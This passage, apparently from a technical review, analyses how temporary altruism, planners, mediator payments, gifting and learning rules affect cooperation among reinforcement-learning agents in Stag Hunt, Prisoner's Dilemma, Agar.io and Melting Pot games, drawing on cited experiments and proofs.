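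Tang and colleagues tried several rewards, including the group average, which corresponds to α = 1. In the standard version of the game, where an agent loses points when it is eaten, this reward produced the best pair of agents. The agents trained on the group average for 40 million steps. Tang and colleagues then spent 3 million steps retraining only the part of each network that predicts future reward, because predictions learned under the old reward would have misled the agents. Finally, the agents trained on their own rewards for 17 million steps. This is an altruism schedule in which α drops once, from 1 to 0.

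| Training | Payoff | Catches with the partner nearby | Attacks on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish throughout | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Best of several selfish runs | 3.82 | 1.94 | 0.30 |
| Group average only | 3.84 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| Group average, then selfish | 4.34 | 2.03 | 0.55 |

Cooperation fell only slightly after the agents became selfish, and their payoff rose by 13%. Tang and colleagues attribute the rise to a better balance between hunting together and hunting alone. The rise also means that the agents had not maximized the group's average payoff while they were training on it.

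This is the most encouraging result for temporary altruism among these experiments, but it comes from three runs. Training several selfish pairs and keeping the best could also achieve most of the improvement over ordinary selfish training. The team did not extend the selfish phase to check whether cooperation would eventually decline.

A small change to the rules of Agar.io made altruism a poor choice. In the aggressive version, an agent loses no points when it is eaten, so the group's total reward rises whenever one partner eats the other. When each agent was rewarded with the group average, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner for its partner to eat it. The agents almost never hunted together, and their payoff was 4.62.

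Another temporary reward worked much better. Tang and colleagues left the agents selfish but removed the bonus for eating the partner, which led them to hunt together and earn 5.97. After the original reward returned, their payoff rose to 8.91. Since both agents earned about the same, their group average was also close to 8.91, nearly twice what the agents trained on that average had earned. Only the best pair went on to train with the original reward, so the experiment did not test whether the self-sacrificing agents would have changed their behavior under it.

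## Cooperation after an outside planner is switched off

In games much simpler than Agar.io, Baumann and colleagues trained selfish learners alongside a planner, a separate program that hands out extra rewards and punishments, and then switched the planner off. The learners were never altruistic, but as with an altruism schedule, only their own payoffs could sustain cooperation once the intervention ended.

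### A planner that looks one step ahead

Each learner has one adjustable number, θ, and cooperates with probability x = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). It repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction that raises its own expected reward. The planner observes both learners' actions and adds between −3 and +3 to each learner's reward. It aims to maximise their total payoff in the original game, excluding these additions.

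Ordinary reinforcement learning would not work for the planner, because its rewards have no direct effect on that total. They only affect what the players learn next. The planner therefore predicts each learner's next step, Δθ, and tries to maximise the total payoff V after that step, which is approximately

V + Δθ₁ ∂V/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V/∂θ₂.

The derivatives measure how the total changes as each player becomes more cooperative. If more cooperation from player 1 would raise the total, the planner adjusts its rewards so that player 1's own learning moves toward cooperation. A small penalty on the size of the rewards keeps them from being larger than necessary.

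Both learners started with a 0.25 probability of cooperating. In each run, they played 4,000 one-round episodes with the planner and then 4,000 without it, and each game had ten runs. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken used the payoffs worked through earlier. The Stag Hunt gave each player 3 if both hunted and 1 if both foraged. If only one hunted, the hunter got 0 and the forager got 2. The critical belief in this game is 1/2, so selfish learners that start at 0.25 end up foraging.

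| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is mutual cooperation an equilibrium for selfish players? | no | no | yes |
| Mutual cooperation without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation after the switch-off (± standard deviation) | 0.48% ± 0.4 | 53.8% ± 29.4 | 99.6% ± 0.0 |
| Total payoff without a planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
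| Total payoff with the planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Total payoff after the switch-off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

### Three games, three outcomes

In the Stag Hunt, cooperation rose slightly after the planner left. By then, each learner's partner was hunting almost all the time, so hunting was also the best choice for a selfish player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is dominant, cooperation collapsed, though not completely within 4,000 episodes. Each cooperator adds 2 to the total payoff, so an average total of 2.60 means that an average of 0.30 players cooperated per round, compared with 0.01 in the runs without a planner. If both players had cooperated equally often, mutual cooperation would have occurred in at least 2.25% of rounds, but it occurred in only 0.48%. So in some runs, one player was still cooperating fairly often while the other almost always defected.

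Such delays are expected with this kind of learner because its step size is proportional to x(1 − x), which is about 25 times smaller at x = 0.99 than at x = 0.5. A learner that cooperates almost all the time therefore changes very slowly at first, even when defection earns a higher reward.

Chicken was probably further from settling. Against a partner that almost always cooperates, defecting gains a player only about 0.5, half as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. How soon one player starts to exploit the other depends on small differences between them. The standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points is about what ten runs spread evenly between 0% and 100% would give, and they might be spread that way if the experiment had stopped them at different stages of the same decline.

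The payoffs support this reading. In Chicken, the two players' payoffs total 6 for mutual cooperation, 5.5 when one exploits the other and 2 for mutual defection. An average total of 5.73 means that mutual defection occurred in only about 1% of rounds, so nearly all the lost cooperation was replaced by one player exploiting the other. When selfish learners had no planner, this exploitation occurred in about 94% of rounds. The 53.8% is therefore weak evidence that half of the cooperation in Chicken would last, and a longer selfish phase would probably have lowered it.

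### When the planner can only redistribute

Baumann and colleagues also tested a revenue-neutral planner, which had to take from one player whatever it gave to the other. Altruistic mixing is also revenue-neutral. In these games, it transfers α/2 of the payoff difference from a lone defector to a lone cooperator.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation with a revenue-neutral planner | 91.4% ± 1.0 | 98.9% ± 0.1 | 69.2% ± 45.3 |
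| Transfer above which learners that start at 0.25 reach cooperation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Transfer under a team reward (α = 1) | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

These percentages are for the end of training with the planner still on. The team did not report a switch-off test for this variant.

The Stag Hunt average combines two very different outcomes. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would give exactly this mean and standard deviation. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in a Stag Hunt is to make mutual hunting more attractive and mutual foraging less so, which redistribution cannot do. That may explain why the game was harder for the planner, but redistribution can still solve it. Giving the lone hunter more than 0.5 at its partner's expense is enough to start moving both learners towards hunting, and the planner could transfer up to 3.

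The planner may have learned too slowly in the failed runs. When one player hunts more in this game, the total payoff rises only if the partner is hunting too. At the start, this effect on the total is half as large as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it shrinks towards zero as the learners forage more. A planner that has not found the right transfers by then gets almost no signal about how to improve them. An unrestricted planner gets the same weak signal but can use it more effectively, because it can reward both players for hunting.

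An altruism schedule avoids this race because the formula sets the transfers from the first episode. At α = 1, the transfer is large enough in all three games to turn these learners towards cooperation from their starting point of 0.25. The 69.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often altruism would work in this Stag Hunt. However, the planner has the advantage that it can transfer more than the amount that equalises payoffs. In the riskier Stag Hunt described earlier, even a team reward leaves the bad equilibrium in place, but a larger transfer to the lone hunter would remove it.

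Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, prove that payments between players can support the outcome with the highest total payoff in any finite game. This requires a mediator that makes both the payments and the prescribed strategies binding, so each player must accept or decline the whole arrangement. Once an altruism schedule ends, selfish players are not bound by any such commitment.

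### Why a fixed budget can fail

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) asked how much a mediator must pay to move learners to a chosen equilibrium, assuming very little about how they learn. The mediator knows the game and can pay players but not fine them. It succeeds if, as the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds at the target equilibrium approaches 100% and the average payment per round approaches zero.

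The learners only have to be no-regret learners. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round, given what the others did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the others do. Typical algorithms keep total regret after K rounds to roughly √K, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

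Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer all such learners. Their proof uses a game with a good and a bad equilibrium and two learners that normally stay at the bad one. If the mediator's offers give either learner a reason to leave, the two play a combination of actions for which the mediator must pay them more than 1/2 in total, then return to the bad equilibrium. With a budget of B, the mediator can afford this fewer than 2B times. The learners' regret stays within the √K rule. They can spend all but B² + 2B rounds at the bad equilibrium, so a mediator with a budget of 10 can move them away from it for at most 120 rounds.

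The same argument applies to the Stag Hunt in the planner experiment. The mediator must offer at least 1 to get a forager to hunt alone, and the learners can collect such offers until the money runs out.

If the total budget can grow, a mediator can steer players to a target strategy with average payments that shrink to zero. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays 1 to a player who follows the target strategy when someone else does not. It also pays a small bonus b to every player who follows the target, whatever the others do. A player then always does better by following it, and once everyone does, the mediator pays only the bonuses. Zhang and colleagues show that with a suitable b, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink in proportion to K^(−1/4), where K is the number of rounds. Sixteen times as many rounds would halve the average payment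 but multiply the total by eight.

This result covers games in which each player chooses once and the target equilibrium involves no randomising. In games with several moves, a mediator that sees only the moves players actually make may need to offer larger payments per round. Zhang and colleagues show this with a many-player Stag Hunt in which situations where a payment would help are rare.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends steering to a mediator that does not know the players' payoffs and sees only outcomes. The mediator must learn the game while it recommends actions and pays the players. Its average payments shrink at least as fast as about K^(−1/8), so the total can still grow without limit. In the paper's Stag Hunt experiment, the players soon followed the recommendations, but the mediator took much longer to settle on recommending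 that both hunt.

### Payments that cannot stop

A mediator that can only make payments cannot cheaply sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperated in nearly every round for almost no payment, each could have earned about 1 more per round by always defecting, so their regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The mediator must therefore keep paying each player about 1 per round. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, allow for such permanent payments if the benefit justifies the cost. Here, paying the two players a total of 2 per round would raise their combined payoff from 2 to 6.

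The planner in the experiment sustained cooperation with much less intervention because it could also punish. It first rewarded cooperation, while cooperation was rare. Once defection was rare, punishing it required less, and the amount the planner handed out per round fell towards zero. But cooperation still depended on the threat of punishment, so it collapsed when the planner was switched off. A decline in the amount handed out therefore does not show that an intervention is no longer needed.

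Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, designed incentives meant to stay in place. An operator slowly adjusts a charge or subsidy for each player until it matches the effect of that player's actions on everyone else's costs. The resulting equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that each set of charges leads to exactly one equilibrium, so if the operator removed the charges, the only equilibrium left would be the selfish one.

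### Why the Stag Hunt result still holds

A theorem shows that a mediator with a fixed budget cannot guarantee cooperation in a Stag Hunt for every possible no-regret learner. This is consistent with the experiment, where the planner needed only 4,000 episodes to establish cooperation that lasted, because the experiment used one particular learning rule.

Learners can satisfy the no-regret condition in bad equilibria as well as good ones. Two players who forage together forever have no regret, because neither would have earned more by hunting alone. They would also have no regret if they hunted together for 1,000 rounds and then both foraged forever. Under any altruism schedule, learners that play some equilibrium of the current game in every round have no regret, and when α reaches zero, they may choose the equilibrium in which both forage. No schedule can therefore guarantee lasting cooperation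 from every no-regret learner.

Common algorithms are more predictable. Once both learners in this Stag Hunt hunt more than half the time, their own payoffs lead them towards always hunting, and they no longer need the planner's rewards. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that favours actions with high total rewards so far, behaves the same way.

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies learners whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and rewards. For a common type of policy-gradient learner, it proves that large enough payments over enough steps can bring the learners as close as desired to the best outcome, provided their starting strategies give every action a nonzero probability.

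In a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5 for hunting together and 2 for foraging together, a payment plan designed for fast learners cost 5.6 in total over 500 steps and always brought them within the required distance of the best outcome. With slower learners, the same plan succeeded only 13% of the time. A plan designed for the slower learners succeeded 99% of the time but cost 10.6. A temporary intervention can thus have a finite total cost, but a designer who overestimates how fast the agents learn may end it too early.

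*Game of Coins* (Spiegelman, Keidar and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves a similar result for cryptocurrency miners. Each currency divides a reward among its miners in proportion to their computing power, and miners switch whenever they can earn more elsewhere. If no two miners have equal power, a designer can move them from any equilibrium to any other by temporarily raising some rewards. The miners stay after the rewards return to normal because no miner can gain by leaving. The designer may have to change the rewards several times and let the miners settle after each change. An altruism schedule is less flexible, since it has only one weight to vary.

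Some learners also take a long time to react when rewards change. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* identifies this as a major obstacle for a mediator, because past payments continue to affect what no-regret learners do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating under a team reward earns 1 more per round than defecting, and after α drops to zero it earns 1 less. A multiplicative-weights learner adds up these differences. If it starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect and then spends 4,000 rounds at α = 1, it needs another 4,000 rounds at α = 0 to become equally likely to do either again. An experimenter using such learners would have to make the selfish phase longer than the altruistic one before treating any remaining cooperation as lasting.

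## Gifts and learning rules that leave agents selfish

Planners and altruism schedules both depend on someone outside the group to set the agents' rewards. An alternative is to let selfish agents give each other rewards. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an action that transfers some of an agent's reward to others, and found that it greatly improved learning in a game about a shared resource. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, measured how often gifts lead selfish learners to the better equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. To be worth using, an altruism schedule should lead learners there at least as often.

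### Gifts that never pay

Wang and colleagues give every action a second version that includes a gift, so a player in a Stag Hunt can hunt or forage, with or without giving. The giver loses a fixed amount, usually 10, and the other players share it equally, so the group's total reward stays the same.

In a one-shot game, a gift lowers the giver's payoff by the full amount and the other players can't make up the loss, so the same action without the gift always gives a higher payoff. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that nobody gives in any pure-strategy equilibrium, and that these equilibria match those of the original game one for one. Gifting never changes the original equilibria, whereas an altruism schedule changes them temporarily before restoring them, which misled the players in the three-action game described earlier. Neither method can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's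 Dilemma.

In the Stag Hunts the team tested, each player gets 2 if both hunt, and a forager always gets 1. A lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10, which the team calls low, medium and high risk. According to the team, gifts help by offsetting this loss. At medium risk, a lone hunter who receives a gift of 10 ends up with 4, more than the 1 it would get from foraging without a gift.

This explanation is incomplete, because a forager who receives the same gift gets 11. The gift arrives whatever the recipient does, so on average it leaves the advantage of foraging over hunting unchanged. It could still sway a learner with little experience if that learner happened to receive gifts more often while hunting.

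The equations that Wang and colleagues use for policy-gradient learners suggest a different cause, which is that giving reduces the giver's own reward. Such a learner reinforces an action in proportion to how often it chooses the action and how far the action's payoff exceeds the learner's average payoff. Giving lowers that average, which makes both actions without gifts look better by comparison.

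Suppose two players at medium risk each hunt without giving 40% of the time and choose each of the other three actions 20% of the time. Without giving, hunting pays −1.2 on average and foraging pays 1. Each player's average payoff across all four actions is −4.32, including the cost of giving but not gifts received, which raise every payoff equally. Hunting without giving beats that average by 3.12 and foraging without giving beats it by 5.32, but the players choose the first twice as often, so it gets the stronger reinforcement (0.4 × 3.12 = 1.25, against 0.2 × 5.32 = 1.06). If gifts cost nothing, hunting would pay less than the average and would become less likely.

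Costly gifts thus favour whichever action the player already prefers. In these games, selfish players hunt only if they expect their partner to hunt at least 75% of the time. Players who lean towards foraging would end up foraging anyway, so gifts matter mainly for those who lean towards hunting, but too weakly to end up hunting without them. This fits the team's numerical analysis, in which gifts enlarged the basin of attraction of mutual hunting at all three risk levels, and larger gifts enlarged it more.

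### Results over 1,024 runs

The main experiments used deep Q-networks, Q-learners that make their estimates with a neural network. The agents acted at random 30% of the time at first and 1% later. The percentages below are the shares of 1,024 runs that reached the better equilibrium.

| Stag Hunt | Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
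| Medium risk | −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk | −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three players | −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players | −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two players, ten rounds | −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most where selfish learners almost never hunted. Even so, about four in five two-player runs and more than nine in ten four-player runs failed to reach the better equilibrium. In the larger groups, each agent plays the same action against all the others, so more partners have to start hunting at about the same time.

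At low risk, gifting made the result slightly worse, by 3.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that doubling the number of actions makes exploration harder, and that uncertainty about the partner favours foraging. But the difference is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The agents' initial exploration probably explains much of the pattern without gifts. If random choices include both actions, an agent that favours hunting but explores 30% of the time hunts 85% of the time. This exceeds the critical belief of 75% at low risk, so it is enough to keep its partner hunting. Two untrained agents should both favour hunting in about a quarter of runs, close to the 25.4% observed. The critical belief is 87.5% at medium risk and about 92% at high risk, so even two agents that start out favouring hunting have reason to stop.

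If this is right, a simpler remedy, less exploration, might work as well as gifting. Agents that explored only 10% of the time from the start would hunt 95% of the time when they favoured hunting, enough to sustain it at all three risk levels. About a quarter of runs should then succeed, slightly more than with gifts. The team did not report testing this.

### Generosity without a timetable

Gifting needs no altruism schedule because the agents learn to stop giving. Wang and colleagues show this in a single run, chosen because it reached the better equilibrium. Both agents started out overestimating the value of gifts. They gave often at first, then less and less, and ended up hunting together without gifts.

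Gifts fade whether or not they have worked. Each gift reduces the giver's reward by 10 even if the partner is still foraging, so agents may stop giving before hunting is established. A designer who controls α can keep it high until both agents hunt reliably.

A team reward would also be a stronger intervention in these games. It halves the critical belief, to about 38%, 44% and 46% at low, medium and high risk. If both agents start out favouring hunting, they would then keep hunting despite 30% exploration, so at least a quarter of runs should succeed at every risk level. Some runs might also succeed when the agents start out favouring different actions. The designer would have to reduce exploration before removing the team reward. Nobody appears to have run this comparison with the same learners.

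Gifting still requires the designer to let agents transfer reward and to choose the size of the gift, which has to grow with the risk. It is most attractive when no central authority can change the agents' rewards, but a designer who trains all the agents in a simulation usually can.

In repeated games, gifts could also create new equilibria, because a player can make its future behaviour depend on receiving one. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, but such equilibria do not arise in their ten-round game if the agents care only about their total payoff. A player who withholds the last gift saves 10. Because that player can then forage for 1 per round, its partner can punish it by at most 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds, or 9 in total.

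With a gift of 5, the threat could work. One player could demand a gift in the first round and refuse to hunt for the rest of the game without it. The other would do better to give it. If both then hunt in all ten rounds, the giver ends with 15 and the one who demanded the gift ends with 25. A player who withholds the gift gets 2 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 11. Selfish agents could therefore learn to demand gifts in return for cooperation, and such gifts would not fade.

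### Testing beliefs and leaving bad equilibria

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) builds a preference for better equilibria into the learning rule. Each player holds a belief about how the others play and chooses a nearly best response to it. All players keep their strategies fixed for many rounds, and then some of them test whether what they saw fits their belief. A player whose belief fails the test picks a new one at random.

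A player whose belief passes may still replace it, with probability ξ^f(u), where ξ is a small number, u is the payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Players that expect higher payoffs are therefore less likely to experiment.

Their Stag Hunt pays 4 each for hunting together, 3 for foraging whatever the partner does, and 0 for hunting alone. With f(u) = u and ξ = 0.1, a player still replaces a belief that passes its test about once in 10,000 tests if both hunt, and once in 1,000 if both forage. When one player changes its belief, its new behaviour can make the other's belief fail. Both then pick new beliefs at random and may end up in either equilibrium, but they stay longer in the one that pays more.

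Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the payoff of the worst-off player. The payoff for hunting alone doesn't affect which equilibria these are. The rule therefore favours hunting even when the risk would keep ordinary learners foraging, or when a full team reward would leave the bad equilibrium in place.

Helping the worst-off player is a different aim from maximising the group average. In the earlier exploration example, one equilibrium gives the players 10 and 2, and the other gives them 5 and 4. A designer who wants the highest average would choose the first, while this rule favours the second. In the three-action game where a schedule leaves both players with 1, the rule favours the equilibrium that gives them 4 each.

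The rule can also reward a player for being hard to satisfy. Yang and Wu give an example in which two players want to meet but prefer different events. The player with a slightly lower f experiments more often, and the pair spends most of its time at the event that player prefers. Selfish designers who each control one agent would have a reason to make their own agent harder to satisfy.

The guarantee requires a very large number of rounds. In the Stag Hunt with ξ = 0.1, the paper's sufficient condition requires more than 7,600 rounds per test to detect beliefs that exceed the allowed error by 0.1. Since players leave mutual foraging only about once in 1,000 tests, leaving it could take millions of rounds. A smaller ξ strengthens the preference for hunting but lengthens the wait.

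Large groups make the search harder. If a player faces six others with two actions each, and estimates the probability of each action to the nearest percentage point, it has about a trillion possible beliefs to draw from. Each player must also know its own payoff function, see what the others do, and change strategy only at agreed times.

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) extend the rule to games with changing states and to players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions. Strategies can then depend on past play, so the rule can favour cooperation sustained by threats. They prove that remembering more rounds never lowers the worst-off player's expected payoff in the outcomes the rule favours.

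In their main application, competing firms repeatedly choose how much to produce. Under suitable conditions, the rule leads every firm to earn more than the competitive benchmark, and identical firms can earn close to monopoly profits. These gains come at customers' expense, so an equilibrium that is better for the learners can be worse for others.

Wang and Wu acknowledge that the method needs a model of the game and coordinated restarts, and that the number of states grows quickly with memory. Two players with two actions each have 85 possible histories if they remember three rounds, and about 1.4 million if they remember ten. Both papers on the rule are theoretical, so its speed in practice is uncertain.

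Learners can manage with much less information, but the guarantees are then weaker. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) studies agents that see only their own noisy payoffs and reinforce an action less when its payoff falls below their recent average. Chasparis had proved that agents using an earlier version of the rule, without this comparison, favour equilibria in coordination games, but he had not shown which equilibria they favour.

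### Regret when the others respond

Ordinary regret holds the other players' actions fixed, so it leaves out how they might have responded to a different choice. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of regret that includes these responses.

They illustrate the difference with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting a cooperator and 0.2 each for mutual defection. Two players follow tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying each other's last action. Each player's ordinary regret is 0.4 per round, because defecting would have earned 1 instead of 0.6 if the partner had kept cooperating. Under the new definition, each player's regret is at most 0.4 over the whole game, because the partner would have retaliated after any defection except one in the last round.

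The same idea can make hunting more attractive. In Liu and colleagues' Stag Hunt, players get 1 each for hunting together and 0.5 each for foraging together. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0.1 and the forager 0.8. Against a partner that hunts half the time, a player gets 0.1 less by hunting than by foraging in the current round. A player that also hunts half the time recovers this loss in the next round if hunting now raises the partner's chance of hunting by at least 1/6.

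Minimising the new regret directly is difficult, so the team also uses a local version, which covers changes to the strategy in one round at a time. They tested it in 10,000 runs of the Stag Hunt with random initial strategies, 100,000 learning steps per run and a memory of one, two or three rounds. They report that it led players to mutual hunting more often.

No theorem yet guarantees this result, and Liu and colleagues list provable equilibrium selection as future work. Low regret alone cannot guarantee it, because two players who always forage, regardless of what happened before, also have no regret under the new definition.

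The proof for the local method also covers only players that respond weakly to each other, because it assumes that the influence of past rounds fades quickly. For two players, the probability of any action can differ by a factor of at most 8/7 between any two histories, which rules out tit-for-tat. In the Stag Hunt, one player's choice could then change the partner's chance of hunting in the next round by at most 1/15, well below the 1/6 needed in the example above.

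A second algorithm in the paper allows stronger responses, but it requires partners to change their strategies slowly and every player to keep exploring. Both algorithms also use the partners' full strategies, meaning the probability of each action after every remembered history. A designer who trains all the agents can supply this information, but an independent learner that sees only actions and rewards would have to estimate it. An altruism schedule requires only that the designer observe every agent's payoff and change each agent's reward.

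## Shared rewards in seven-player resource games

An altruism schedule has to start high enough to break agents' selfish habits. In small games, researchers can work out that level from the payoffs. In a long game played by seven neural networks, they have to find it by experiment. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck trained groups of selfish agents, then made them share more and more of their rewards until they cooperated. This measured how much altruism it takes to end a selfish convention. They never reduced the sharing afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether cooperation would last once the altruism ended.

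### The self-interest level

Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other agents. The self-interest level of a game, s*, is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. If s* is near 1, agents need to share very little of their reward for cooperation to be preferred.

In the common fund described earlier, seven players contribute money and the fund doubles it. Contributing a dollar lowers the contributor's training reward by s and returns 2/7, so it increases that reward overall if s is below 2/7. The threshold s* is therefore about 0.29, and the corresponding altruism weight α is about 0.83. If the fund tripled the money, s* would be 3/7 and α about 0.67.

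### Three games and a growing group

The team used three games from Melting Pot, a public collection of test environments for groups of learning agents.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches and earn a reward of 1 per apple. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain in the patch, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. An agent that takes an apple gets the full reward but bears only part of the resulting loss of future apples.

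Clean Up also has seven agents that earn a reward of 1 per apple, but apples grow only while a river's pollution is below 40%. Pollution builds up over time. Agents can clean the river, but they earn nothing directly for doing so.

Externality Mushrooms has five agents. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

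Each agent had its own network and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. The team first trained one selfish agent alone, then added other selfish agents until the game was full. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept their patches alive in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the total reward collapsed. Overharvesting increased an agent's reward at first, but once every agent did it, the apples ran out early and they all received less.

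The team then lowered s in nine steps. At the first step, an agent's own reward counted twenty times as much as every other agent's, and at the last, all rewards counted equally. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 moves. The team reasoned that if even groups with selfish habits come to cooperate at some value of s, there is probably no selfish equilibrium left there. They estimated s* as the largest s at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

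### How much sharing it took

The table gives average total rewards near the threshold, with standard deviations over the five runs.

| s | α | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.63 | 208 ± 231 | not listed |
| 0.33 | 0.78 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.83 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.91 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 0.96 | not listed | 4,313 ± 504 |

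Commons Harvest recovered in all five runs by s = 0.29, which puts the α threshold at about 0.78 to 0.83. Clean Up did best at s = 0.25, which puts its threshold at about 0.83 to 0.88. If one treats each game as a single choice, taking an extra apple in Commons Harvest leaves the other six agents with 2.5 to 3 fewer apples in total, and giving up one apple to clean in Clean Up brings the others 2 to 2.5.

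The difference between the two games is uncertain because it depends on the significance threshold. Clean Up's total at s = 0.29 counted as worse than the best under the team's threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.06). Under the more usual threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

Some groups also recovered well before the threshold. At s = 0.46 in Commons Harvest, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since a run cannot yield fewer than zero apples, at least one of the five must have yielded more than 400. The estimates are therefore for the amount of altruism that reliably ends the selfish convention, and a group may by chance need less.

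In Clean Up, sharing rewards changed who did the cleaning. In one reported run, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples.

A specialist cleaner like this depends on the altruism weight. At s = 0.25, it receives an eighth of every other agent's reward. If the other six agents pick 4,613 apples in equal shares, the cleaner's training reward is 577 and each harvester's is 673. When α falls to 0, the cleaner gets nothing and each harvester gets 769. The cleaner would then earn more by picking apples, even if fewer apples grew as a result.

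### Groups without selfish habits

The team also formed new groups from agents that had only played alone. Fully selfish groups failed to cooperate in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Groups with a team reward succeeded, and groups at s* did even better, possibly because agents with a larger stake in their own reward can more easily tell which of their actions helped. In the stepwise experiment, one Clean Up run became unstable when s was very low. A schedule for these games might therefore work better if it starts at an α of about 0.85 rather than near 1.

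Groups without selfish habits also learned to cooperate when they shared slightly less than s* required, though more slowly. Groups with selfish habits had not reliably given them up at that level of sharing. Cooperation and selfishness may therefore both be stable at that level, which is the condition for hysteresis. If so, cooperation that arises at a high α would survive at least a small decrease in α. The evidence is indirect, because the selfish groups might also have learned to cooperate with more training.

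### Mushrooms, where sharing did slight harm

In Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total reward. The game is not a social dilemma for these agents, because even a selfish agent does best by eating green mushrooms. Eating green earns less than eating red at first, but more green mushrooms then grow, and the agent profits when others eat them. In a comparison of trained policies, total reward was highest when one of the five agents favoured red. Sharing had no conflict to remove, and it probably made each agent's own best strategy harder to learn.

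PPO agents that started in a full group of five did not learn this strategy. They ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, although each would have gained by switching. Agents that started alone and gained partners one by one learned to eat green mushrooms. A lone agent gets 2 from a green mushroom, twice as much as from a red one, while an agent in a group of five gets 0.4. By the time the immediate reward had shrunk, the agents had learned to value the later growth.

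Adding players in this way resembles lowering α. An agent that plays alone bears all the consequences of its actions, and each new player reduces its share of them. Commons Harvest and Externality Mushrooms therefore roughly test a temporary change in incentives. Agents kept their good habits in Externality Mushrooms, where selfish agents had no reason to drop them, but lost them in Commons Harvest, where agents gained by overharvesting. The comparison is imperfect because a larger group is also more crowded and harder to coordinate.

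### The missing return sweep

If α falls from 1 to 0 at a steady rate, it is below the thresholds for both Commons Harvest and Clean Up for more than three quarters of the schedule. The experiment does not show whether cooperative agents would keep cooperating below those thresholds, but it gives some reasons to doubt that they would.

In Commons Harvest, the team took one set of policies from a selfish run and another from a run at s*. The selfish agents typically picked the last apple in a patch, while the cooperative ones held back. The team then ran 225 episodes with each possible mixture of the two in a group of seven. Every additional cooperator raised the total reward, but an agent always earned more with the selfish policy, however many of the others cooperated. The choice between these two policies is therefore a seven-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperation cannot last once the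 agents return to self-interest.

Real learners have more than two options. An agent might learn to hold back only while others do, which could make restraint worthwhile even for selfish agents. The policies in the comparison were fixed, so none could adapt when a partner began to overharvest. The result therefore suggests, but does not prove, that cooperation would fade.

Clean Up is harder to predict. The selfish policies also cleaned the river, but they typically waited until it was more polluted. At least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution, so the total reward jumps when a second cooperator joins the first. Selfish agents may find some cleaning worthwhile if they expect help. If so, a schedule could leave them cleaning more than they did before it, though probably less than under shared rewards.

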